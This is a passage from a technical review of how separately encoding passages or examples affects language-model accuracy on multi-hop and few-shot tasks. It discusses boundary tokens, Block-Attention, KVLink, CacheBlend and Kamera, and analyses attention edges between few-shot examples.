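These experiments show that encoding passages separately does damage beyond the loss of cross-passage attention, but not how much of the loss on multi-hop questions that damage explains. Chen and colleagues approached that question by trying to repair the passage boundaries while still encoding the passages separately.

KV Packet puts eight trained vectors before each passage and eight after it. These vectors, called "boundary tokens" here, take up token positions but correspond to no words. They can't carry a fact from one passage into another, because the same sixteen vectors surround every passage and the model encodes each wrapped passage alone.

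To train them, Chen and colleagues used the model as its own teacher. With ordinary attention, it generated a continuation $G$ for a set of passages and a query. They then fed the same text to the model with separately encoded, wrapped passages, and adjusted the boundary tokens to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{t=1}^{|G|}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P^{t}_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,P^{t}_{\text{student}}\right)$$

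Here $P^t$ is the predicted distribution for the $t$-th token of $G$, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the student's distribution is from the teacher's. Training used 256 to 512 examples and left the model's own parameters fixed.

The decomposition compares four conditions on the same 2,000 HotpotQA questions. The scores are macro F1, which is the average of the F1 scores of the individual questions:

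| | Passages encoded separately | Passages attend to earlier passages |
|---|---|---|
| Without boundary tokens | 0.215 | 0.460 |
| With boundary tokens | 0.423 | 0.443 |

In the top row, restoring attention between passages adds 0.245, but restoring it both lets facts pass from one passage to another and removes the extra sinks. In the bottom row, where the boundary tokens have already repaired much of the damage, restoring attention adds only 0.020.

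Chen and colleagues computed 95 per cent intervals with a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly draws questions at random from the 2,000 and recalculates the difference between two conditions. The shares below and the differences in the last two columns are calculated from their published figures.

| Step | Macro F1 [95 per cent interval] | Share of the macro F1 loss | Micro F1 | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
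| Add boundary tokens | +0.2089 [0.1888, 0.2293] | 85% | +0.175 | +0.153 |
| Restore attention between passages | +0.0198 [0.0035, 0.0362] | 8% | +0.046 | +0.019 |
| Remove boundary tokens | +0.0173 [0.0013, 0.0340] | 7% | −0.020 | +0.016 |

The three steps add up to the whole loss of 0.2460, and the loss of attention between passages accounts for $0.0198/0.2460\approx 0.08$ of it. If the total is treated as fixed, the interval for that share runs from about 1 to 15 per cent. The interval excludes zero, so attention between passages seems to help a little. An experiment with 200 questions could easily have missed an effect of two points.

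The 8 per cent figure depends on the measure. Restoring attention accounts for about 10 per cent of the loss on exact match and about 23 per cent on micro F1, which pools the words of all answers and so gives long answers more weight. Chen and colleagues published no uncertainty intervals for these two figures, so it's hard to know how reliable the 23 per cent figure is. On all three measures, the boundary tokens recover more than four fifths of the loss.

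HotpotQA questions that need only one passage also dilute any average effect of early integration. If only 27 per cent of the 2,000 questions needed both passages, as in Min and colleagues' sample, and those questions accounted for the whole benefit, their average gain would be $0.0198/0.27\approx 0.07$. That would still be modest next to the overall loss, but hard to call negligible.

### Direct questions collapse too

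MuSiQue allows a cleaner control because its multi-hop questions are built by chaining single-hop ones. For 100 of these questions, Chen and colleagues also asked the last step directly, naming the bridge entity. In the invented example, they would ask "Where was Ilse Maren born?" as well as "Where was the director of *The Salt Orchard* born?" They used Llama-3.2-3B and kept all 20 passages in the prompt.

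Macro F1 on the direct questions fell from 0.449 with full attention to 0.040 with isolated encoding and no boundary tokens. Answering a direct question takes only one fact from one passage, so a loss of multi-hop integration can't explain this drop. On the multi-hop questions, macro F1 fell from 0.235 to 0.036. Missing integration may have caused some additional loss there, but both scores under isolated encoding were too close to zero to reveal it.

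Boundary tokens raise the scores from near the minimum, and Chen and colleagues used them to test a second change. They compared encoding the passages one at a time with encoding them in groups of up to four neighbours. The boundary tokens were trained on a mixture of datasets. Recovery is the score with boundary tokens as a percentage of the full-attention score.

| Encoding | Question | Isolated | Isolated with boundary tokens | Full attention | Recovery |
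|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One passage at a time | Direct | 0.040 | 0.316 | 0.449 | 70.4% |
| One passage at a time | Multi-hop | 0.036 | 0.133 | 0.235 | 56.7% |
| Groups of up to four | Direct | 0.108 | 0.414 | 0.449 | 92.2% |
| Groups of up to four | Multi-hop | 0.001 | 0.208 | 0.235 | 88.5% |

When the model encodes passages one at a time, performance recovers less on multi-hop questions than on direct ones, as we would expect if the lack of attention between passages also lowers multi-hop scores. But this depends on the measure, because in absolute terms performance remains further below full attention on direct questions (by 0.133) than on multi-hop ones (by 0.102).

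Grouping raises recovery for multi-hop questions by about 32 points. It reduces the number of boundaries and lets passages in the same group attend to one another, so either change could explain the gain. If 20 passages stand in random order and form five groups of four, a given pair shares a group with probability $3/19$, or about 16 per cent, so grouping wouldn't reconnect the gold passages for most two-hop questions. The chance that some pair of gold passages shares a group is higher for MuSiQue's three- and four-hop questions. But direct questions, which had no gold passages to reconnect, also gained 22 points from grouping. Fewer boundaries is therefore the likelier explanation for most of the improvement.

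The samples are small, so differences of a few points in the table mean little. When Chen and colleagues split their 2,000 HotpotQA questions into subsets of 100, recovery had a standard deviation of about 10 points across subsets. A second set of boundary tokens, trained only for MuSiQue, produced recoveries of 106 per cent for both kinds of question after grouping, which Chen and colleagues attribute to chance. The fall from 0.449 to 0.040 is far too large to be noise of this kind.

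A lookup test supports the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues placed facts in prompts of about 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 tokens, which they encoded as 4, 8 and 16 pieces. Without boundary tokens, the F1 fell from 0.613 to 0.328 as the prompts grew, while with full attention it fell only from 0.868 to 0.801. Prompt length and the number of pieces increased together, so the test can't separate their effects.

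### What the boundary tokens may have learned

The boundary tokens may do more than repair the damage at passage boundaries, although the decomposition assumes that is all they do. Their training rewarded any change that made the model's output more like its output under full attention. If the undamaged model combines some facts before it sees the question, the boundary tokens could reproduce its output by causing the question's tokens to combine those facts instead. Restoring cross-passage attention would then add little, even though the undamaged model relies on it.

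The trained vectors could do this in two ways. Every token in a passage can attend to the eight vectors before the passage, which can change how the model encodes all of it. The eight vectors after the passage can attend to all of it, and could hold a summary that the question's tokens then attend to. Prefix-tuning and similar techniques use trained vectors like these to adapt a model to new tasks without changing its weights.

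Chen and colleagues' transfer tests suggest that the tokens learned something about the tasks they were trained on. If they only repaired boundaries, they should work on any text. Tokens trained on short biographies raised F1 on biographies from 0.06 to 0.96 but lowered it on HotpotQA from 0.24 to 0.18. Tokens trained on HotpotQA did well on biographies (0.88) but slightly lowered the score on planted facts, from 0.39 to 0.36. So "boundary repair" is too narrow a name for the 85 per cent, though this isn't direct evidence that the tokens compensate for lost integration. Transfer was also poor between the biographies and the planted facts, and neither task requires integration.

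This objection doesn't apply to repairs that involve no training, such as the shared prefixes and random filler described above. They could not have learned a substitute for early integration, and they still recovered much of the loss. But most of that evidence comes from lookup tasks. *EPIC* (2024) describes another repair without training, which recomputes only the first few tokens of each passage with attention to the preceding text and preserves accuracy across a range of datasets. This restores a small amount of attention between passages, so it can't separate the two causes either.

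Chen and colleagues never trained the boundary tokens for use with full attention, and adding them there lowered macro F1 by 0.017. If the score fell only because the tokens were used in a setting they weren't trained for, the drop hides some of the benefit of restoring attention. Comparing isolated passages wrapped in the tokens directly with ordinary full attention gives a gap of 0.037, or 15 per cent of the loss. Losing attention between passages therefore accounts for roughly 8 to 15 per cent of the loss in macro F1 if the tokens don't compensate for it, and could account for more if they do.

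A better test would train the boundary tokens only on single-passage questions, with the same kind of text and answers as the multi-hop questions, and then evaluate the tokens on the multi-hop questions. That training would not reward combining passages. MuSiQue's direct questions would be suitable, but Chen and colleagues used them only together with other data.

Other researchers put more weight on the missing attention. *CacheWeave* (2026) attributes the substantial loss on tasks that span several passages to missing interactions between them, and *CacheClip* (2025) lists lost attention and repeated sinks as two separate problems. *CacheRepair* (2026) compared separate and joint caches for 256 MuSiQue prompts in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and found that they differ throughout the passages as well as at the boundaries, which counts against the idea that only the first few tokens go wrong. But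 a cache can differ without lacking a fact the model needs. In *Fast KV Compaction via Attention Matching* (2026), encoding chunks of text separately changed the model's behavior more than encoding them together, even when the chunks were unrelated.

Acharya and colleagues report the results that are hardest to explain with a pure boundary account. If the copied first block worked only as a sink, a few tokens of it should have been enough, because the spikes sit on the first few tokens. Instead, accuracy dropped substantially as they shortened the copy, and they concluded that sinks are not the whole explanation. Even with a full-length copy, the model did worse than under full attention on multi-hop tracing, a synthetic task that requires following a chain of references through the text, though it did about as well on lookup and question answering. Early integration should matter most for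 long chains, because the model has a limited number of layers in which to follow them once it reaches the question. The natural questions in HotpotQA need at most two steps, which may be too few to show the effect.

### Why masking one pair does less damage

Masking attention between a single pair of gold passages avoids most of these complications. The later passage can still attend to the start of the prompt, the instructions and every other earlier passage. Its first token therefore still has earlier tokens to attend to, so it should not become an attention sink.

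How much this matters depends on where passage tokens normally attend. *Irminsul* (2026), a paper on reusing caches, measured this for chunks at different positions in a sequence. In two of three attention designs, including the grouped-query attention that Llama 3.1 uses, chunks as far as 3,584 tokens in sent roughly 40 to 60 per cent of their attention to the first 32 tokens of the sequence. In the third design, the attention sink seemed more local.

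The larger the share of attention a mask removes, the more it inflates the remaining weights. In an invented example, a passage token gives 50 per cent of its attention to the start of the prompt, 2 per cent to the other gold passage, 18 per cent to the rest of the earlier text and 30 per cent to its own passage. Masking that gold passage multiplies the remaining weights by 1.02. Isolated encoding removes all the attention to earlier text, 70 per cent of the total, and multiplies the remaining weights by 3.3, in every layer and for almost every passage token. The contrast holds for any prompt whose start draws much more attention than a single passage. The exception is a prompt that opens with the masked passage, because the mask would then remove the attention to the start too.

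The gentler mask still lets information travel between two passages through a third, so a null result under it can't rule out early integration by that route. An intermediate design would mask every pair of passages but let all of them attend to the real start of the prompt. This would block the indirect routes and keep a single attention sink, without trained tokens that might compensate. Zhang and colleagues' shared prefix is close to this design, and it narrowed but did not close the gap to full attention. Testing it on MuSiQue's direct and multi-hop questions would help show whether the remaining gap is related to combining facts. If it is, performance should drop more on the multi-hop questions.

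## Models trained or patched to use separately encoded passages

A model can answer most HotpotQA questions even when it encodes each passage without attending to the others. Ma, Wang and Lan (2024), in *Block-Attention for Efficient Prefilling*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to use separately encoded passages, and it answered 72.3 per cent of the questions correctly. A comparable model with full attention scored 74.8 per cent. The first model can't combine facts from different passages before it reaches the question, so if it combines them, it does so at the question's tokens or while writing the answer.

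A model trained to combine passages only when it reads the question can therefore come close to the full-attention score on this dataset. The implications for ordinary models depend on what the training changed and on whether the full-attention score is a fair standard.

### Training with the mask in place

Block-Attention uses the block-diagonal mask described above. Ma and colleagues fine-tuned the model with this mask so that training conditions matched those in use. The data included 20,000 questions from TriviaQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, a multi-hop dataset built from Wikipedia. Each question came with ten retrieved passages and an answer written by a larger Llama model. They trained the model on every example once with the block mask and once with full attention. They trained the comparison model on the same data with full attention only.

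The scores below are substring-match percentages for outputs of up to 200 tokens. HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA are the multi-hop datasets, while the other two consist mainly of questions about a single fact.

| Training | Attention between passages in the test | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention only | Yes | 74.8 | 73.2 | 61.5 | 75.8 |
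| Full attention only | No | 42.1 | 42.9 | 48.3 | 66.5 |
| Both ways | No | 72.3 | 72.2 | 60.4 | 75.1 |
| Both ways | Yes | 75.2 | 73.6 | 62.2 | 76.2 |

Ma and colleagues report a gap of 1 per cent or less between the first and third rows on all four datasets, but the gap on HotpotQA is 2.5 points in their own figures. Training still removed about 92 per cent of the loss from isolated encoding on HotpotQA and 97 per cent on 2WikiMultiHopQA, the two multi-hop datasets, and about 92 per cent on the two single-fact datasets. If the model had needed to combine passages before seeing the question, and training had repaired only the damage at passage boundaries, the multi-hop scores should have recovered less than the single-fact scores.

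The bottom two rows make a useful masking experiment because the same model was trained and tested under both conditions. Letting the passages attend to one another adds 2.9 points on HotpotQA and 1.4 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, but it also adds 1.8 on Natural Questions and 1.1 on TriviaQA. Much of the small benefit therefore seems unrelated to combining facts. The differences between datasets are too small to interpret without error bars, and the HotpotQA figure includes a large share of questions that need only one passage.

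### When the full-attention score falls too

Yang, Hou and colleagues (2025) got worse results with Block-Attention in *KVLink*, where they used it to train a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B, on their own mixture of data. The model scored 64.3 on HotpotQA, 10 points below a version trained on the same mixture with full attention. The gap on Natural Questions was almost 11 points, so the larger loss wasn't specific to multi-hop questions either.

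The broadest comparison comes from Shi, Zheng and Lou (2026), in *KVShareArena*, a benchmark for methods that reuse caches. Its multi-hop test has 1,000 HotpotQA questions, with whole Wikipedia articles as passages and prompts of up to 29,000 tokens. For each model, the benchmark fixes two reference scores in F1. The floor is the closed-book score, and the ceiling is the score when the model processes the complete prompt with full attention. A method's result is the share of the distance between them that it covers:

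$$\text{PGR}=\frac{S_{\text{method}}-S_{\text{floor}}}{S_{\text{ceiling}}-S_{\text{floor}}}$$

PGR stands for performance-gap recovered. A value of 0 means the passages did not help, and 1 means the method matched full attention.

| Model | Ceiling minus floor (F1) | PGR, isolated encoding without training | PGR, Block-Attention | Change in the model's own ceiling after Block-Attention training (F1) |
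|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.353 | 0.32 | 0.40 | −0.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.338 | 0.03 | 0.12 | No drop |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.289 | 0.41 | 0.55 | −0.39 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.327 | 0.19 | 0.30 | No drop reported |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.316 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.17 |

Block-Attention beat untrained isolated encoding on every model, but on four of the five it closed less than half of the gap between isolated encoding and full attention. When Shi and colleagues gave the fine-tuned models full attention again (last column), three did much worse on multi-hop questions than before fine-tuning. A fourth, Qwen3-14B, lost 0.08 on questions about scientific papers.

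A fine-tuned model can therefore look as if it needs no attention between passages because training has damaged its use of that attention. The Llama model is the most extreme case. Its ceiling, the score with every passage in view and full attention, fell by 0.39. This left it about 0.10 below the original model's floor, the score with no passages. With the passages encoded separately, the fine-tuned model scored about 0.16 above that floor. Measured against the fine-tuned model's own ceiling, Block-Attention would seem to have more than closed the gap. Shi and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring every result against the original model's floor and ceiling.

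The problem doesn't directly apply to the first experiment. Ma and colleagues compared their model with one trained separately for full attention, and their own model still scored 75.2 when they removed the block mask. Shi and colleagues say they followed the published recipe but don't explain why the outcome differs. Scoring may account for part of the difference. F1 penalises every extra word, whereas the earlier measure only required the right answer to appear somewhere, so a model trained on full written answers could lose F1 by giving longer replies that are just as correct. But longer replies can't easily explain why the fine-tuned Llama scored 0.26 higher with the block mask than without it, unless the mask also changed the length of the model's replies.

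The trained boundary tokens from the previous section performed worse on this benchmark than in Chen and colleagues' own HotpotQA test. On the same Llama model, they raised PGR from 0.41 to 0.61, recovering about a third of the loss from isolated encoding, compared with 85 per cent in the HotpotQA test. The remaining two thirds could reflect boundary damage that the tokens failed to repair in longer prompts, or missing attention between passages.

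With isolated encoding and no training, all five models lost a larger share of the distance on multi-hop questions (59 to 97 per cent) than on questions about a single document (29 to 60 per cent). A loss of early integration would produce this pattern, but so might other differences between the tests, since the multi-hop test uses separate articles and the single-document test uses consecutive pieces of one text.

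### A narrow channel between passages

Yang and colleagues tried a compromise, KVLink, that lets a little information pass between passages before the model sees the question. KVLink encodes each passage separately and then adds up to five trainable "link tokens" after it. The link tokens can attend to their own passage and to everything before it, including earlier link tokens. The passages' ordinary tokens can attend only within their own passage. The model processes the link tokens when it assembles the prompt, and the question can then attend to them.

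This makes room for early integration at the link tokens, which can combine facts from two passages without any information about the question. Yang and colleagues trained the link tokens together with the model's own parameters for 6,000 steps. They compared versions with no link tokens, one, and five, and a version trained on the same data with full attention. These are the accuracies for Llama-3.2-3B, in per cent:

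| Dataset | No link tokens | One per passage | Five per passage | Full attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 65.9 | 68.8 | 69.5 | 74.3 |
| MuSiQue | 28.8 | 32.5 | 35.8 | 41.5 |
| Natural Questions | 62.1 | 64.0 | 64.4 | 69.7 |
| TriviaQA | 73.3 | 73.6 | 73.7 | 76.2 |

The full-attention scores on HotpotQA and MuSiQue are higher than the original model's 69.3 and 34.8, so training did not make isolated encoding look better by lowering the full-attention baseline. Most of the improvement with isolated encoding came from training alone, since the same Llama model scored only 24.6 on HotpotQA and 2.2 on MuSiQue with isolated encoding and no fine-tuning.

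Five link tokens then closed 43 per cent of the remaining gap on HotpotQA and 55 per cent on MuSiQue, compared with 30 per cent on Natural Questions and 14 per cent on TriviaQA. The 1-billion-parameter version shows the same order, with 89 per cent on both multi-hop datasets, 69 on Natural Questions and 53 on TriviaQA. Without link tokens, the trained model scored nearly a third below the full-attention score on MuSiQue, the largest relative loss, and about a ninth below it on HotpotQA and Natural Questions. MuSiQue's questions are harder to answer from one passage, so this pattern would be expected if some of them benefit from early integration.

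The gain on Natural Questions shows that link tokens also help when there is nothing to combine. They give the model a few extra positions to compute with, and they may soften the boundary between passages. Yang and colleagues didn't train a version in which each link token could attend only to its own passage, which would have separated these effects from the exchange of facts. The larger gains on multi-hop questions suggest, but don't establish, that early integration can help a model that has been given a way to do it.

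### Putting connections back

Restoration is the reverse of attention knockout. The experimenter starts with separately encoded passages, puts back part of what separate encoding removed, and measures how much accuracy recovers.

CacheBlend is the best-known restoration method for text. It compares the stored caches with what the tokens would have produced if they had attended to earlier passages, then recomputes the tokens that differ most, with attention to those passages. If a few tokens normally hold the combined facts, this should restore multi-hop accuracy with little computation.

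Recomputing some of the tokens recovers part of the lost performance. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, with a budget of 15 per cent of the tokens, average PGR on multi-hop questions rose from 0.21 to 0.44. All four Qwen models improved, but the Llama model fell from 0.41 to 0.33. Yang and colleagues recomputed 18 per cent of the tokens in Llama-3.2-3B and raised its HotpotQA score from 24.6 to 32.7, far below the 69.3 that the original model reached with full attention. The choice of tokens matters. When Shi and colleagues recomputed randomly chosen tokens instead, in a supplementary test on Qwen3-8B, most of the gain disappeared in the setting where isolated encoding had done the most harm.

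These gains are poor evidence that the recomputed tokens carry facts from one passage to another. The method from *EPIC* reached an average multi-hop PGR of 0.46 in the same benchmark while recomputing only the first two tokens of each passage, less than half a per cent of the text. Those tokens come before nearly all of the passage's facts, so they are poorly placed to connect those facts to anything else, but they are where the extra attention sinks form. CacheBlend also raised PGR on single-document questions, from 0.55 to 0.81, so at least part of what it repairs also helps with questions that don't require combining passages.

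### Kamera: a correction for images

The strongest evidence that restored connections carry specific content comes from images and video. Ma, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Kamera*, studied models that reuse the caches of pictures, video frames and page images. They call each piece a chunk. For a chunk $B$ that normally follows a chunk $A$, they defined what isolated encoding loses as

$$\Delta=\text{KV}(B\mid A)-\text{KV}(B\mid\varnothing)$$

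The first term is the cache of $B$ when the model processes it after $A$, and the second is the cache of $B$ processed alone, with its positions corrected. To get $\Delta$, they ran the model once on both chunks together. They then kept only the strongest $m$ patterns in the difference, using singular value decomposition, and added this reduced version back to the isolated cache:

$$\text{KV}(B\mid A)\approx\text{KV}(B\mid\varnothing)+U_mV_m^{\top}$$

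With $m=16$, each token's correction is a mixture of the same 16 directions, and storing the corrections takes about 6 per cent as much memory as the chunk's cache. The calculation doesn't use the question, so if the corrections restore an answer, $B$ had absorbed something useful from $A$ before the question.

The main test used MM-NIAH, a benchmark that hides target items in long sequences of text and images. The accuracies are fractions of 1.

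| Model | Task | Questions | Chance | Full processing | Isolated chunks | With rank-16 correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | Reasoning | 56 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Retrieval | 61 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| Kimi-VL | Reasoning | 56 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| Kimi-VL | Retrieval | 29 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.52 |

Ma, Eitzinger and colleagues describe isolated reuse as halving accuracy, which fits only one of the four rows. In the other three, accuracy falls by 29 to 36 per cent. The samples are also small. The drop in the last row is six questions, with an unpaired 95 per cent interval from a gain of 4 percentage points to a loss of 46. In the first row, the undamaged model got about 33 of 56 questions right when guessing would get 28, so its score is weak evidence of whether it can reason over images at all. The correction's consistency across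 the four rows is stronger evidence than any single row.

The retrieval task also doesn't need two chunks, because it has a single target image. The paper argues that the target must "bind to the query", but the question can still attend to the image even when the image is encoded in isolation. The large drop on retrieval looks more like the collapse on direct questions in the previous section, where the model had trouble finding one fact. The paper describes the reasoning task as multi-hop, so it is the more relevant of the two.

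A third test, on documents of two page images, comes closest to providing the evidence the argument requires. It compares multi-hop questions, which require both pages, with single-hop questions. With isolated pages, accuracy on the single-hop questions stayed at 0.57, but accuracy on the multi-hop questions fell from 0.41 to 0.28 in one model and from 0.28 to 0.15 in another. General damage at the page boundary should have lowered accuracy on both kinds of question. The rank-16 correction raised multi-hop accuracy to 0.39 and 0.24, and a rank-64 correction restored it fully. The paper doesn't report the number of questions, so it is hard to say how firm the contrast is.

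Two further controls suggest that the correction holds information about the particular chunk that came before. Putting neutral filler in front of $B$ instead of $A$ gave $B$ earlier tokens to attend to but did not reduce the deficit. When Ma, Eitzinger and colleagues replaced all the preceding video frames with frames from a different clip, the original correction left the model's predictions further from the right ones than no correction did. On four video tasks, a repair aimed only at attention sinks restored 4 to 21 per cent of the answers that isolated encoding had changed, while the rank-64 correction restored at least 93 per cent.

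So in these models, image chunks absorb something from earlier chunks that later helps with the answer. The same paper found no such effect in text. The model answered two-hop MuSiQue questions about as well when the two supporting paragraphs were encoded separately as it did with full processing. Separate encoding lowered accuracy when the text was presented as page images, but not when the same facts were presented as ordinary text.

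One plausible reason is that text identifies things by name. If both passages contain "Ilse Maren", the question's tokens can attend to the name in one passage and match it to the name in the other. An object in a video frame has no name to match, and identifying it may depend on earlier frames. The text result is also consistent with the collapse that Chen and colleagues saw on MuSiQue with 20 isolated passages. Two paragraphs have only one boundary between them and no distractors, so isolated encoding has much less opportunity to cause errors.

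### What training can change

Pretraining may also affect whether a model integrates passages early. Developers usually fill each training sequence by joining several documents, a practice called packing. They can let the tokens of one document attend to the documents before it, or mask that attention. With the mask, the model is never trained to use one document to predict the next, though it still learns to use earlier paragraphs of the same document.

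Prato, Sodhani and colleagues (2025) tested this choice in *Effect of Document Packing on the Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning Capabilities*. They continued training small open-weight models on the articles behind HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, packing together articles from the same question's list. Then they trained the models to answer questions from memory, writing out the relevant articles before giving the answer. Gemma 2 2B answered 58.6 per cent of the HotpotQA questions correctly with one article per sequence, 63.7 per cent with two, and 61.2 per cent with two when attention between them was masked. When they doubled the batch size, the three scores were 60.1, 65.7 and 60.3 per cent.

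Prato and colleagues conclude that packing has no benefit without attention between documents. The second set of scores supports that, but in the first set about half the benefit remains with the mask. When the same articles shared a sequence in every pass through the data, accuracy fell to 57.0, below the score for single articles.

These results don't measure what happens between passages in a prompt, because the models in this study answered without any passages to read. They could combine only what was in their parameters or in text they had just written. The mask affected what the models learned from each article. When passages are in a prompt, they share one sequence and ordinary causal attention connects them, whatever mask the developer used between documents in training. A model pretrained with that mask could still link passages as it learned to link paragraphs within a document,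 though it might do so less readily when the passages come from unrelated sources. A test of this would apply the same passage-to-passage knockout to two models that differ only in the pretraining mask.

The study shows that attention during training can affect how well a model later combines facts, and fine-tuning with a block mask is also this kind of training. When Ma and colleagues trained on 2WikiMultiHopQA questions with the passages isolated, any change that helped the model join facts at the question also reduced its training error. After about 800 steps, the model did nearly as well with the mask as without it. Its HotpotQA score is good evidence that joining facts at the question can be enough for most of what an 8-billion-parameter model can answer on that dataset. But the original Llama model may already have worked this way, or it may have combined some facts in the passages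 and learned to join them at the question during those 800 steps. The fine-tuned model's scores are compatible with both explanations, and only masking the original model can distinguish them.

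## Few-shot prompts: masking attention between examples

Blocking attention between parts of the context can sharply reduce accuracy when those parts are solved examples instead of factual passages. In a few-shot prompt, the model sees several inputs with their correct outputs, followed by a new input, and has to infer the task. One such prompt pairs Moldova with Chisinau, Georgia with Tbilisi and Tanzania with Dodoma, then ends with Germany, for which the correct continuation is Berlin. The examples correspond to the passages and the new input to the question, so early integration would mean that later examples draw on earlier ones before the model reaches "Germany".

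Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, studied five tasks of this kind in Gemma-2 2B, a small open-weight model. On two of them, the model lost about half its accuracy when it had to process each example separately.

### Replacing a connection instead of deleting it

Bakalova and colleagues divide the prompt into positions. Each example has an input, a separator, and an output, followed by another separator before the next example. A position can span several tokens, so "Kuala Lumpur" is one position. An edge is the connection from one position to a later one across all layers and heads.

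To remove the edge from A to B, they leave attention on but replace the keys and values that B gets from A. The replacements come from running the model on a second prompt that has the same separators and the same number of tokens, but random words for all the inputs and outputs. All other positions still get the original keys and values. B still receives information that there is an example at A, but not what the example contains.

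This method avoids the extra attention sinks that made isolated encoding hard to interpret, because the first token's keys and values are the same in both prompts. However, random words carry information too. One task is to capitalise a word ("mousse" becomes "Mousse"), and the random outputs in the published sample are all lowercase. Removing an edge may therefore give later examples evidence for the wrong task, which could do more harm than giving them no evidence.

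### What the parallel circuit recovers

In this study, a circuit is the set of edges left intact. The "parallel" circuit keeps only the edges from each example's input to its own output, from each output to the final separator, and from the new input to the final separator, where the model predicts the answer. The model can form a separate record of the task at each example and collect these records at the final separator, but it cannot use one example when processing another. Earlier research had proposed this as the main mechanism.

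Bakalova and colleagues then added edges between examples until they had a small circuit that came close to the full model. These are the accuracies with ten examples in the prompt, in per cent, on 100 test inputs per task:

| Task | Full model | Parallel circuit | Chosen circuit | Edges added to the parallel circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a word | 100 | 96 | 96 | None |
| Present to past tense | 99 | 93 | 94 | Each input to the next input, each output to the next output |
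| Person to sport | 91 | 80 | 87 | The same |
| Country to capital | 88 | 41 | 80 | The same |
| Capitalising a word | 99 | 55 | 97 | Each output to every later output |

The chosen circuits reach at least 90 per cent of the full model's accuracy, except the country–capital circuit with three examples, which falls slightly short, at 79 per cent against the full model's 90. Edges to and from the earlier separators mattered little. With ten examples, removing all of them from the full model lowered its accuracy by at most 8 percentage points.

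Different tasks needed different edges between examples. On the capitalisation task, connecting outputs to later outputs restored performance, and none of the other three groups of edges helped. On the capitals task, connecting inputs to later inputs raised accuracy from 41 to 81 per cent. Connecting outputs to later inputs instead raised it to 82 per cent, so the chosen circuit is sufficient but not the only one that works.

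With 100 test inputs, the 7-point gain on sports could be chance, but the 42-point gain on capitalisation could not, since its unpaired 95 per cent interval runs from about 32 to 52 points. Larger models show the same effect on capitalisation. The parallel circuit scored 16 per cent in Gemma-2 9B and 34 per cent in the 27B version, and adding the edges between outputs raised these scores to 97 and 90. On the capitals task, the parallel circuit did much better in the larger models, scoring 78 and 80 per cent, within about 12 points of the full model.

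Misleading random words can't be the whole explanation, because Bakalova and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch with some edges missing throughout. These models had to infer a linear function from solved examples, and each missing edge had an attention weight of zero, with nothing put in its place. Shallow models with only the parallel edges did much worse than unrestricted ones, and adding connections between outputs closed all or nearly all of the gap. Training with the mask, which worked well for factual passages in Block-Attention, did not fully compensate here. A shallow model has few layers for the remaining work at the end of the prompt.

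### Which edges act before the new input

One of the edges between inputs runs from the last example's input to the new input. This edge corresponds to letting the question attend to a passage, so part of its benefit may be unrelated to early integration.

When the prompt contains a single example, there is no second example to receive information from the first, yet the parallel circuit named only 23 per cent of capitals correctly, compared with 80 per cent for the full model. Adding the edge from the example's country to the new country raised the score to 46 per cent.

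Bakalova and colleagues tested the two routes separately in the country–capital circuit. With ten examples, accuracy fell from 80 to 65 per cent when they corrupted earlier countries only in what the final separator received from the examples' outputs, and to 73 per cent when they corrupted them only in what the separator received from the new input. With three examples, the first corruption lowered accuracy less than the second, from 79 per cent for the intact circuit to 70 rather than 58. So in this task examples draw on earlier examples, but the new input also draws on those earlier examples directly.

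Capitalisation is the clearer case. The attention edges it needs connect the examples' outputs, which all come before the new input, so the information passed along these edges can't depend on the word the model will be asked to capitalise.

### What the examples pass on

Bakalova and colleagues tested what an edge carries by swapping in keys and values from prompts that differed in only one respect. Replacing the examples with other valid ones tests whether the particular words matter. Mismatched pairs, such as France with London, keep the kinds of input and output but break the relation between them. Random words remove both the kinds and the relation.

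Swapping in other valid examples did no harm, even when the swap affected both the edges between examples and those leading to the final separator. The model therefore didn't need information about which countries had appeared earlier. Edges between inputs carried information about the kind of input, such as that they were countries. Edges between outputs carried information about the kind of output and sometimes about the task itself. In capitalisation with three examples, accuracy was 89 per cent with the circuit intact, 81 per cent when the swapped outputs were capitalised but wrong, and 56 per cent when they were random words. The model made copying errors more often when it lacked information about the kind of output.

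The attention edges from the examples' outputs to the final separator generally carried the relation between input and output. The exception was the sports task, where mismatched pairs preserved more than 90 per cent of accuracy as long as each pair contained an athlete and a sport.

The examples pass on a general description that any other valid example could have supplied. A two-hop question requires more specific information, since connecting a film to its director's birthplace would mean carrying a particular name from one passage to another.

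### Ambiguous examples

Edges between examples matter more when some examples fit two tasks. The past tense of "put" is "put", so this pair fits both forming the past tense and copying. Bakalova and colleagues built past-tense prompts in which seven of the ten examples were ambiguous like this. The full model still scored 95 per cent, but the parallel circuit fell to 56 per cent, mostly because it copied the new verb. Adding edges between neighbouring examples raised the circuit's score only to 68. A larger set of edges, including edges through the separators, raised it to about 90.

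They then changed what the final separator received from each kind of example within this larger circuit:

| Examples changed | Source of the replacement | Accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 90 |
| Ambiguous | Prompt with only ambiguous examples | 90 |
| Ambiguous | Prompt with only unambiguous examples | 94 |
| Unambiguous | Prompt with only ambiguous examples | 2 |
| Unambiguous | Prompt with only unambiguous examples | 46 |

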